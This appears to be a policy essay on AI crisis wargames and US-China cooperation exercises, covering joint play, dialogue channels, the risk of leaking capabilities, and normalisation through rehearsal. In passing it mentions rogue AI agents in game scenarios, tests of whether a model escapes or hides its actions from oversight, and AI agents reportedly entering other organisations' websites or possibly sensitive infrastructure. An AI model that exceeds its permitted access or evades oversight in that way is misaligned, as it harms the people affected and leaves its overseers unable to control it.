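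The organisers would need about 109 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as World Climate's on urgency, and somewhat more because players in the same session influence one another. RAND's AGI exercises had filled roughly 700 places by October 2025, so a trial of this size looks feasible, though recruiting that many officials would be much harder than recruiting that many analysts.

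The only disadvantage for the waiting group would be playing three months later. The organisers could no longer compare the groups once both had played, so before the waiting group's turn they should collect any other data they want, such as whether players had contacted another agency or asked for a plan to be changed. They should also ask both groups how likely they think the game's scenario is. If playing sharply raised that estimate but didn't improve the quality of recommendations, the exercise would have made officials more worried without helping them do their jobs better.

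## What happens when a rival's own experts or officials take part?

An American official who rehearses an AI crisis with colleagues playing China learns how Americans expect China to behave. In a joint exercise with Chinese players, she can ask them which offices in Beijing would have to approve a call to Washington, or why Beijing might see a warning as a threat. The Chinese players learn about Washington in the same way.

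American and Chinese officials took part in two exercises on cyberattacks in 2011, Nick Hopkins reported in the Guardian in April 2012. CSIS arranged them with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with close ties to China's Ministry of State Security. In the first, each side described what it would do if a sophisticated computer virus attacked it. In the second, each side knew that the attack had come from the other country. James Lewis of CSIS said that the first had gone well and the second "not so well".

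Two sessions are weak evidence, but the result fits what American players did in Robot Insurgency, where they wanted China's help against an attacker that threatened both countries. A shared danger is therefore a sensible subject for a first joint exercise. But an exercise that covers only shared dangers leaves out the accusations that would probably stop the two governments from talking.

### What the other side's answers are worth

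Officials have reasons to misrepresent their own government. They may hide a real plan, act tough because a superior will read the notes, or act helpful because their government wants to look responsible. Experts without an official post can speak more freely, but may not know what their government would do.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that American officials think there is a 50% chance that Beijing would act in good faith on a warning about a dangerous AI agent. If it would, its players respond helpfully in 90% of games. If it would exploit the warning, it tells its players to look helpful, and they manage this in 80% of games. After seeing a helpful response, the officials should raise their estimate to

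0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53%.

They have learned almost nothing. If players from a government acting in bad faith would look helpful in only 20% of games, the same response would raise the estimate to 82%. The strength of a friendly move as evidence therefore depends on how easily the players could fake it, and faking is usually easy in a game that has no real consequences for them.

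Information about procedure is more reliable, because players have less reason to invent it. If a Chinese player says that a duty officer would need permission from two ministries to answer an American call, Washington can plan for the delay. The player might be preparing an excuse for not answering later, but the two governments could check by placing a test call at night.

Joint play can also expose misunderstandings. Organisers can ask each team to write down what it meant by its own moves and what it thought the other team's moves meant, and then compare the answers. A team of Americans playing China can't provide this information, however well they know the country.

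Adjudication is harder in a joint exercise than in a national one. If umpires have to decide whether a Chinese AI system could break into an American network, they have to take a position on what both countries can do. The Day After format avoids this, but participants can make promises easily because nobody faces the consequences if a promise is broken.

### The confidence-building proposal

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists shared exercises among the steps rivals could take to make each other less nervous. The paper reports on a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Andrew Reddie, one of the two lead authors, helped design the SIGNAL wargame.

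A confidence-building measure is a step that reduces uncertainty between states, and it can be formal or informal. During the Cold War, for example, governments set up direct telephone lines, exchanged data on troop movements and invited foreign observers to military exercises. For large AI models, the workshop's participants proposed six:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
- documents in which developers describe a model and its risks
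- watermarks and other ways to show where content came from
- joint red teaming (testing a model by attacking it) and tabletop exercises
- sharing datasets and evaluations

Shoker and colleagues argue that such measures suit a fast-moving technology because they are usually voluntary, involve few parties and are easy to change. Governments can start small and turn them into formal rules later. But governments can also abandon them easily, often when relations are at their worst.

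In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon had crossed the United States, China's armed forces refused a hotline call from the US Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues report several explanations from researchers. One was that the Chinese military thought such openness would put it at a disadvantage by making bold American behaviour seem normal. Another was that, in the Chinese system, "the impulse is to not be blamed for a mistake", so no officer wants to pass on the message.

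Joint exercises could help a hotline work because accepting an invitation in a quiet month is easier than answering a call in the middle of a scandal, and an officer who has practised the call may worry less about blame. A weaker argument is that a hotline may work only if both sides agree about the dangers, and that exercises could help to produce that agreement. This is plausible but partly circular, since a government that distrusts hotlines may distrust exercises too.

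Experience with other joint exercises suggests that their benefits are limited. For more than a decade, the American and Chinese armies held an almost annual Disaster Management Exchange, which usually included a tabletop exercise on a flood or earthquake. The exchange took place as recently as 2019, yet the call in 2023 went unanswered. Cooperation on a safe subject did not carry over to a dispute about spying, so organisers who want people to use an AI channel should rehearse that channel.

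Diplomats have also begun to rehearse AI problems. On 7 July 2026, a regional diplomacy exercise took place in Geneva alongside the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states. UN meetings are convenient for bringing different nationalities together because the delegates are already in the same city and no rival has to host. But an exercise in regional diplomacy cannot show whether the United States and China would respond to each other.

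### Lessons from the talks

The first official US-China talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department made up most of the American delegation, while a Foreign Ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of AI, and the Chinese also wanted to complain about American restrictions on the technology. The two governments issued no joint statement.

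An exercise with the same delegations would have had the same problem. The American players would have concentrated on what the AI system was doing and the Chinese players on what Washington wanted. Each side might then have thought the other evasive, when the cause was the choice of delegates. Organisers can avoid some of this by agreeing on roles before choosing people, so that each government sends, for example, an engineer, a lawyer and the person who would answer the phone in a crisis.

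The U.S. and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrow and required little of either side. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, Godek and Elmgren also recommend a narrow scope for dialogue. They think Washington and Beijing can sustain one if meetings are regular and each side gets something useful from it.

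The proposal is modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss how to keep their ships and aircraft safe when they come close to each other. In the AI version, the two sides would agree on what counts as a risk or an incident, share information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives.

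The maritime talks are an encouraging model because they have lasted through more than two decades of quarrels. But Beijing cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI dialogue on the same pattern would probably survive long periods of tension but might be unavailable during a crisis. AI incidents may also be harder to review than naval ones, because both navies can see a near-collision, while only the developer may have the records that explain what an AI agent did.

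Unofficial talks are less prone to this kind of interruption. In a Track II dialogue, experts from different countries meet privately and speak for themselves, and a Track 1.5 dialogue adds some officials. Scholars at the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and international security. Unofficial talks are especially important with governments that have no regular official contact with Washington, such as North Korea's. But nearly all experience with AI talks comes from China, which has many AI specialists who can travel and publish. An organiser seeking North Korean players might find only officials.

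### What players could give away

Critics fear that meeting a rival's experts will help the rival build better AI or show it what one's own country can do. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), another IAPS publication, examines both dangers. The first, proliferation, is the spread of information about how to build AI systems that are useful for attack or have both civilian and military uses. The second, unintended capabilities disclosure, is the spread of information about a country's existing AI capabilities that its government wanted to keep private.

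Safety research can cause proliferation. Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common safety technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It makes the model easier to steer, which reduces accidents but also makes the model more useful to anybody, including an army. Shoker and colleagues are more optimistic because they treat safety research and performance research as separate, and think governments can share safety research while holding back performance research. Guest and Williams's example shows that the two overlap. They are probably separate enough on many topics, but somebody has to check each one.

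A participant may reveal information deliberately, believing that openness builds trust, or may let it slip while discussing something else, such as which research areas a company is investing in. A rival could use what it learned to attack a weak point, work around a strength, or act more boldly because it knew what it faced.

It is less clear whether disclosure also speeds up a race. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models. In one, more information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while in the other this happens only when a small lead makes a developer much more likely to win. They conclude that national security is a firmer reason for caution than racing, which seems right given how much both models assume.

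Participants can reveal more sensitive information in an exercise than in a conversation. Conference speakers can prepare remarks and have a lawyer read them, but players have minutes to decide, and the easiest way to defend a decision is to explain what their own government could do. If an American player says that her agencies could trace an AI agent within a day, the Chinese players learn something even if she is wrong. The table lists topics that Guest and Williams consider low-risk and adds, for each, the direction an exercise would need to avoid.

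| Subject | What players could discuss fairly safely | What could leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing models | Who must test a model before release, and who acts on a bad result | Results for a country's own unreleased models |
| Technical safety | Spotting unusual behaviour, keeping several AI systems safe when they interact, stopping a system from seeking influence | Methods that also make a model more capable |
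| Accidents | Known ways in which an AI system could cause a catastrophe | Which national power grids or hospitals are vulnerable |
| International rules | Red lines and new institutions | Which lines a country's own systems are close to crossing |
| Stopping the spread of dangerous AI | Rules on what researchers publish | The unpublished research itself |

Discussions of AI evaluations need particular care. Guest and Williams think experts can share technical details of tests for abilities that would help an AI system escape human oversight, but they suggest discussing only governance when it comes to tests in general. The distinction makes sense because a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous questions, while a test of whether it hides its actions from a supervisor gives a weapons maker little help.

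Organisers can lower the risk by using fictional models and countries. They can put the players' capabilities on cards, so that a player who says her team can trace the agent in a day is reading from a card. They can also send both delegations the scenario in advance, so that each government can object to a question before anybody has to answer it. Fiction makes the exercise less informative about the real rival, but the exercise can still use the real procedures for making contact.

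None of this prevents ordinary spying. Guest and Williams leave out the risk that travelling to a meeting could make participants easier targets for espionage, which is more serious for serving officials than for professors.

### The dialogue and the incident channel in late 2026

Official talks between China and the US resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN).

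President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up an AI dialogue, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House gave a similar account but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*).

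Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Guest and Williams list that subject among the safer topics, provided nobody brings unpublished technical details. UDN reported that the governments had set the next round for 27 November.

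Their leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent gave a more specific American account, saying both sides had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. President Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

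TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two accounts of the agreement also differ. If Chinese officials think they promised to keep AI systems under control, and American officials think China promised to keep a person in every major military decision, each side could sincerely accuse the other of cheating.

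The incident channel is similarly unfinished. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked who sits at each end and whether the text defines an "incident". He wondered whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, on the possibility of AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had got into other organisations' websites. He found it unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not an attack.

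Another weakness is that the channel is part of the trade talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes new American limits on China's access to advanced chips, a Chinese threat of countermeasures, and a trade truce that needs renewing by January. If the truce fails, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will also be handling the trade dispute. But both men who led the first round are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly, unlike the diplomats of 2024.

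Military officers have separate talks. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. An AI agent that entered a military network would be a matter for both sets of talks, and an official who discovered it might not know which group to call.

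The two governments did not include a joint exercise in the results they announced in September and November, though officials may have discussed one privately. A joint exercise would suit the questions that remain open. Each delegation could receive a dozen one-page cases, such as a stolen model, a market crash, or an AI agent that has accidentally entered the other country's hospital systems. For each case, the delegations would separately mark whether they would use the channel, who would make the call and how long approval would take. They would then compare answers and discuss only the cases where they differed.

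The cases should concentrate on accidents caused by a country's own systems. Comparing the accidents they would report shows each delegation when to expect a call from the other and what silence might mean. It also reveals much less than comparing the attacks that would make them retaliate. That comparison would show each side how much it could do without provoking a response.

Experts could try the cases first in a Track II meeting, since they can drop a bad question without embarrassing anyone. Officials who would run the channel could then try a corrected set. If either government refused to meet, both could still play the cases at home and exchange short reports. Each would edit its report before sending it, but a list of offices and expected delays would still be useful, and the other side could check it by calling the listed offices.

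## Can rehearsing cooperation make an unsafe partner seem acceptable?

Once American and Chinese officials have exchanged lists of whom to call, calling will feel less strange to both sides, which is the purpose of the exchange. Opponents of engagement worry that the other government may also come to seem less dangerous, although nothing about it has changed.

This would be a case of normalisation, in which an option or partner once thought unacceptable comes to seem ordinary. Normalisation is not always a mistake, because people sometimes rule things out for bad reasons. In the constructed example above, sending a warning could make sense even if the recipient would probably ignore it, and an official who realises this during a game has good reason to drop her objection. But the game gives her no reason to trust the recipient, because one of her colleagues was playing it. If players leave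 thinking better of the foreign government without having learned any new facts about it, the exercise has misled them.

An exercise could mislead people in several ways. Players may get used to cooperating, or the scenario may leave cooperation as the only sensible move. A published report may give cooperation more authority, and an invitation may raise the partner's standing. Allies or the partner may also take the exercise as a sign of what a government intends. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and some of the best comes from games about war.

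### Getting used to the idea

Officials have long used games to rehearse nuclear crises they dreaded. The American games of 1958 to 1972 described earlier give little sign that familiarity alone made players readier to use nuclear weapons. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, found that players used them in only two of 26 games.

Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, lists players' reasons for not using nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation came up in 12 games, the lack of a military need in 9, and damage to the country's reputation in 8. Players raised ethical objections in only 3 and worried about setting a precedent in 1. Most of these reasons concern consequences, which designers can change. The designers of a game called DETEX tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could, but the players in charge of American policy still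 could not see how using them would deter further attacks.

That is encouraging, but it cannot show whether playing changed anybody's attitude. Pauly examined players' choices and their explanations, according to *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, a Belfer Center notice for one of his talks. Nobody asked the players for their views beforehand, so the cautious ones may have already been cautious before the game. Many of RAND's staff in the 1950s had fled from the Second World War or lived through it, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, and players of that generation already knew what war was like.

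The order of the games is not good evidence either. Even if both uses of nuclear weapons had come in the second half of the series, that would happen by chance about one time in four (13/26 × 12/25 = 24%). The Cuban missile crisis also fell in the middle of the period, and it must have affected officials' views far more than any game.

Ludvik also questions roughly a quarter of Pauly's decisions about which reason a player was giving, and he finds the descriptions of the scenarios too thin to show when restraint was surprising. One game is described only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not intervene, few people would have expected a nuclear attack. But he accepts that senior players were much more cautious than Stanford students who played similar games. Both groups had played, so the difference probably came from something the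 officials had before they played.

Players may also get used to cooperation more easily than to nuclear war. A player who launches a nuclear weapon sees the disaster within a turn or two, but one who helps a rival contain a dangerous AI agent sees the crisis end. The harms of helping, such as a more capable rival, would appear only years after the game is over. Familiarity could therefore make cooperation look better than it is without making nuclear weapons less frightening.

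The direct evidence that a single session can change people's outlook comes from the climate role-play studies described earlier, in which players' general values shifted. None of those studies measured trust in a foreign government. According to the Hoover Institution, senior decision makers often rely on lessons from games they have played, so any false lesson would persist. It is plausible that familiarity gained in a game makes engagement seem more acceptable, but nobody has measured this effect.

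### A scenario with only one sensible move

Games can normalise hostility as easily as cooperation. *Preparing for War*, Regnier's study from the University of Liège in Belgium, follows one RAND wargame from its design to its reception at NATO. In March 2014, just after Russia annexed Crimea, three RAND employees wondered what would happen if Russia attacked the Baltic states. They built a game with about 20 players commanding NATO's forces and 10 commanding Russia's. The players moved battalions across paper maps in turns representing 12 hours each. In every reported result, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian or Latvian capital within 36 to 60 hours. RAND recommended a force of about seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured.

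Regnier argues that the design made preparing for war the only legitimate answer. Players could not negotiate. The game tested whether NATO could stop an invasion where it happened, but not whether the threat of retaliation elsewhere, or of nuclear weapons, would have prevented it. The designers also decided in advance that Russia's aim was to show that NATO could not protect its members, although scholars disputed whether Moscow wanted this. Regnier concludes that NATO was sure to lose under those settings.

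The criticism is right that the results do not show that diplomacy would have failed, since nobody could try it. But Regnier did not replay the game under other rules, so "sure to lose" is an inference from the results. A RAND researcher told Regnier that the designers had first expected NATO to win easily, which suggests that they did not design the game to produce this result. They also slowed the Russian advance and gave NATO a week's warning. Whether particular forces could hold particular cities is a reasonable question, as long as people remember that it is a narrow one.

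An exercise on AI could tilt the other way through the same design choices. The right-hand column describes an invented exercise.

| Design choice | RAND's Baltic game | An exercise that favours cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves on offer | Military moves only | Detailed joint plans, with one line on acting alone |
| The other side's aim | To divide NATO | To survive the same rogue AI agent |
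| What the organisers measure | Hours until Russia reaches a capital | Hours until the two governments contain the agent |
| What they leave out | Diplomacy, retaliation elsewhere | Cheating, theft, allies' objections |

The second turn of Robot Insurgency has some of these features, since the rogue agents threaten every country and China has hardly any reason to refuse help. This is a legitimate scenario, and players had already faced a possible Chinese attack in the first turn. But an organiser who ran only the second turn would teach players that China is a natural partner.

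*Politically unthinkable*, an article on Cold War nuclear scenarios, argues that scenarios used to support a strategy can make it look more useful than it is if they leave out the political difficulty of using a nuclear weapon. It recommends that designers include political factors seen in real crises. An exercise on sharing AI safety work would therefore include a legislator who learns of the sharing.

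### How a report gains authority

RAND published its Baltic findings in a 16-page report with the conclusion and the number of brigades on the first page. It became one of RAND's most downloaded reports, and NATO's Secretary General sent it to each member's ambassador. In May 2015 the chairman of NATO's Military Committee warned that Russia could take the Baltic states in 48 hours, and a member of the US Congress later asked how to meet RAND's recommendations. Regnier says people came to treat the game as if it were a scientific experiment.

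The game looked scientific partly because RAND ran it 24 times, in different places and with different players. But the main rules stayed much the same, so, as with the repeated AI games discussed earlier, the repetition showed only that the result did not depend on who was playing.

Some of the people who repeated the result knew this. General Philip Breedlove, then NATO's top commander, told Congress in 2016 that what a study finds depends a lot on "how you've been given the problem". Three years later he co-wrote a report that used the game to argue for more deterrence in the region. Another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, held a two-day exercise with 50 senior officials and reached similar results. The exercise produced insights instead of firm recommendations, and Regnier found no sign that NATO used it. This is only one comparison, and RAND also gave far more briefings,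 but it suggests that people are more likely to take up a number and a clear demand than a list of considerations.

The game's effect on policy is harder to establish. Regnier, who worked from documents and one interview with an organiser, calls its direct influence "elusive". NATO agreed in 2016 to send four battalions to the Baltic states and Poland, but the Baltic governments had been asking for troops for years, and Latvia's defence minister said that NATO already knew about the weakness. Four battalions are also only a fraction of seven brigades. The game probably gave people who already wanted a deployment a better argument, more than it changed minds.

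A report on engagement could do the same. If organisers announced that cooperation with Beijing had stopped a rogue agent in nine out of ten games, officials who favoured cooperation would quote the figure, and few would mention that the organisers had written Beijing's replies.

### Allies and rivals as an audience

People outside an exercise may care less about its findings than about why a government is holding it. After the Baltic report, journalists repeatedly asked NATO's Secretary General about the game, and the Latvian minister had to respond to alarm at home. NATO had to defend its policy even though RAND had made no promises on anyone's behalf.

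Military exercises can cause more alarm. In November 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

There is much less evidence about exercises in cooperation. As described earlier, some American officials took a game about a nuclear-armed Iran as the first sign of a change in policy. Researchers have also suggested that China's military distrusts hotlines because they could make bold American behaviour seem normal. Beijing may therefore fear being drawn into accepting Washington's conduct, much as American critics fear that Washington will be drawn into accepting Beijing's.

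An ally such as Japan could reasonably wonder whether the US and China were using a joint exercise to rehearse a deal that would harm Japan's interests. Telling allies beforehand would reduce that fear but make the exercise look more official. Keeping the exercise secret would avoid that problem, but it would look like a plot if someone leaked it.

### The dispute over talking to hostile governments

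According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Americans have argued for decades about whether talking to a hostile government strengthens it, and the question became an issue in the 2008 presidential campaign. *Costs and benefits of engagement* (Serwer, 2014) summarises a debate between Michael Rubin of the American Enterprise Institute, a critic of engagement, and Charles Kupchan of the Council on Foreign Relations, a proponent.

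Rubin argued that engagement gives bad actors recognition and prominence, and that some of them have ideological aims that no negotiation will change. Engagement can also backfire, as when bringing Iran into talks on Syria may encourage it to get more involved there. He wanted officials to prepare the ground first, speak only to people who could deliver results, and stop repeating efforts that had failed. Middle East Quarterly's *Dancing with the Devil* (2014), a favourable review of his book in a journal he once edited, says engaging rogue regimes grants them undeserved legitimacy.

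Critics also fear moral hazard, in which people behave more recklessly because they expect others to bear some of the consequences. If a government wins meetings and help by being dangerous, other governments may see an advantage in becoming dangerous. In Carnegie Council's *Negotiating with Evil* (2010), a former American official lists "rewarding bad behavior" among the reasons not to talk to terrorists, along with the fear that a meeting gives them equal standing with the government they attack. The objection about standing applies less neatly to states, which already have embassies and seats at the United Nations.

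Kupchan replied that engagement often works, whatever the type of regime, and that governments can manage its downsides. He agreed that some partners, such as al-Qaeda, are hopeless. But he thought governments have to try when a rogue state has nuclear weapons, because the alternative could be much worse. Chatham House's *Meeting With North Korea Is a Win for America* (2018) goes further, arguing that diplomacy confers no legitimacy if it is "straightforward and unceremonious" and merely recognises who has the power to deliver something.

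A meeting of engineers in a hotel gives the weaker side much less public standing than a photograph of the two leaders shaking hands in front of flags. In 1989 the US government received signs that Hafez al-Assad, Syria's president, wanted a dialogue. A US official met a Syrian representative secretly in Europe several times, as he later recalled in a piece for the Washington Institute. The talks were interesting but went no further until Iraq seized Kuwait. Keeping them secret let Washington test the possibility of a dialogue without giving Assad any public standing.

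The two sides disagree partly about how much legitimacy a meeting confers, which nobody has measured. Rubin's school can point out that the harm from talking begins with the first meeting, while a channel may never prove useful. The Los Angeles Times' *Talking to the enemy* disputes the idea that failed talks with Syria and Iran would have done no harm. Kupchan's school can answer that a government that waits for an emergency may have nobody to call. If an AI agent spread within hours, two governments would have no time to agree on who should speak for them.

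A private exercise should give a foreign government less legitimacy than official talks would, because no leader attends and neither side concedes anything. It gives the least when colleagues play the foreign government, which may never hear about the exercise. In a joint exercise, moral hazard depends on why the organisers chose the partner. They would invite China because it has leading AI companies, which it would have with or without the invitation. Offering North Korea safety advice after it stole a model would come much closer to rewarding the theft.

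### The invitation to Bletchley

Britain had this argument in 2023, when it invited China to the first global AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The invitation came during a row over alleged Chinese spying in the House of Commons. The Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, said that Britain could not protect the public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row* also quotes Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, as saying that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". He had accused the government of a stance that "smells of appeasement", according to The Independent.

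Former prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation. In a letter quoted in City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, she argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control and would not keep to any agreement. She also cited the decision to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) noted that the critics included members of Sunak's own party.

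Before her letter emerged, Sunak (2023) had argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that no AI strategy could be serious "without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. China and the United States both attended the summit and signed its declaration. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak said that the critics had been wrong.

The critics were wrong if they thought that China would not sign the declaration. Truss's prediction was about whether China would keep its word, and the declaration could not test that because it contained hardly any commitments that anyone could check. Her comparison with Huawei is weak because a conference delegate has no access to a phone network. Duncan Smith's fear about looking weak is harder to assess because neither side offered any measure of how the invitation changed opinions of Britain or China.

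The summit probably added little to China's standing, because Britain already had full diplomatic relations with Beijing. Chinese participation in AI safety work has since become fairly normal, and the invitation may have helped. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that 30 countries, including China and the United States, worked together on an interim international report on AI safety, published in May 2024. Whether this normalisation is harmful depends on what the countries do together.

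### What kind of cooperation to rehearse

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether each of four kinds of technical work on AI safety would advance AI's dangerous abilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They judge verification and shared protocols less challenging for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure or evaluations, though they do not say that rivals should avoid the last two. The last column of the table adds what officials would practise in an exercise on each subject.

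| Area | Possible joint work | A danger for rivals | What players would practise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into it | A hidden flaw in the method that lets one side fake compliance | Checking the partner |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and how to report it | Governments use the process to promote their own interests | Comparing rules |
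| Infrastructure | Sharing software or computers for safety research | One side tampers with the system or misuses it | Relying on the partner |
| Evaluations | Testing what AI models can do | Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities also help to improve it | Showing the partner one's own methods |

Verification is the best subject for organisers who worry about normalisation, because players must assume that the partner may cheat. People who spend a day working out how to catch a false report are unlikely to conclude that Beijing is trustworthy, though they may well decide that an agreement is possible anyway. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open, with rewards for people who find flaws, so that neither side could easily hide one.

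Rivals have shared safety technology before without approving of each other. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Both governments gained from preventing an accident, and the Cold War continued for almost three more decades.

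Bucknall and colleagues compared the four areas using their own judgement, not measurements, and they did not study the benefits of cooperating in each. Some of them also work for organisations that promote dialogue on AI safety. As with RAND's Baltic report, people could repeat the paper's conclusion without its qualifications. Officials might then hear only that experts have found "safe" areas for cooperation with China, which the paper does not claim.

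### Safeguards and what they cost

Organisers can ask players to write down their red lines before they see the scenario. A player might refuse to reveal an unrepaired software flaw or to act without telling allies. At the end, the facilitator reads out the lines that the group crossed, and players explain why. A good explanation may show that the line was badly drawn. If players can say only that crossing it seemed natural at the time, they have found a case of normalisation. However, red lines can exclude the option under study. In a session like Forbidden Options, where players are meant to cross lines, the lines should apply only to the recommendations made afterwards, not to play during the game.

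A team assigned to oppose engagement can also help. It should argue against each offer and, for at least one turn, decide how the foreign government would exploit it. Its members should be people who really oppose engagement, because players easily discount objections from someone who is only playing a role. Downes-Martin and colleagues also suggest placing an "honest broker" from an outside organisation with each team, and identifying players with a stake in one result before assigning roles. They warn that people who distort a game often have good intentions and want to keep out anything that might contradict their beliefs. Organisers who favour cooperation should expect this of themselves. An opposing team adds four or five people to each session and may make officials from the partner country unwilling to attend.

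Another safeguard is to have some groups play the same scenario without engagement, dealing with the AI agent alone or with allies. If they do nearly as well, cooperation was less necessary than it looked. Downes-Martin and colleagues count game boundaries that exclude serious alternatives as a mark of a deceptive game, and this version would reveal such a boundary. Running both versions roughly doubles the number of sessions. Organisers also have to make success without engagement possible, because a version in which it always fails would promote cooperation just as strongly.

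Surveys before and after can then show whether attitudes moved. They should ask separately whether an option is worth trying and whether the foreign government is trustworthy. Suppose that players rate its trustworthiness from 0 to 10. With cooperation in the game, the average rises from 3.0 to 4.2, and without it from 3.1 to 3.4. The part of the rise that comes from rehearsing cooperation is

(4.2 − 3.0) − (3.4 − 3.1) = 0.9 points.

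The 0.9-point change is a warning sign if the briefing gave players no new facts about that government. A rise in support for the option would not be a warning sign, as long as players could say what had persuaded them.

The survey needs more people than most organisers have. The calculation used earlier for the climate game's effect on urgency gives about 109 players for each version. Adjusting for each player's first answer reduces this to 109 × (1 − 0.7²), or about 56, if first and second answers have a correlation of 0.7. Players in the same session influence one another, which raises the number to about 87 if sessions have 12 players and the correlation within a session is 0.05. Each version would therefore need eight sessions. RAND has run more sessions than that on AI, but few other organisers could. Officials may also refuse to record their opinion of a foreign government, so the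 answers have to be anonymous. A third survey some months later would show whether the change had lasted.

Publishing the results carefully takes less effort by comparison. Organisers can put the main limits of the exercise on the same page as the main result, leave out any figure for how often cooperation "worked", and publish the versions with and without engagement together. If what happened to the second Baltic exercise is any guide, these choices make an exercise less influential. Keeping the whole report private would prevent misuse by outsiders, but nobody could check the scenario for bias, and officials who had seen it could still quote it to colleagues who had not.

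Downes-Martin and colleagues expect people to object that such measures are burdensome, expensive and slow, and answer that the effort should match the importance of the game. Colleagues exploring ideas for an afternoon need little more than written red lines and a short survey. A ministry that intends to cite the results when it decides whether to share safety work with a state of concern should also pay for the opposing team and the second version.
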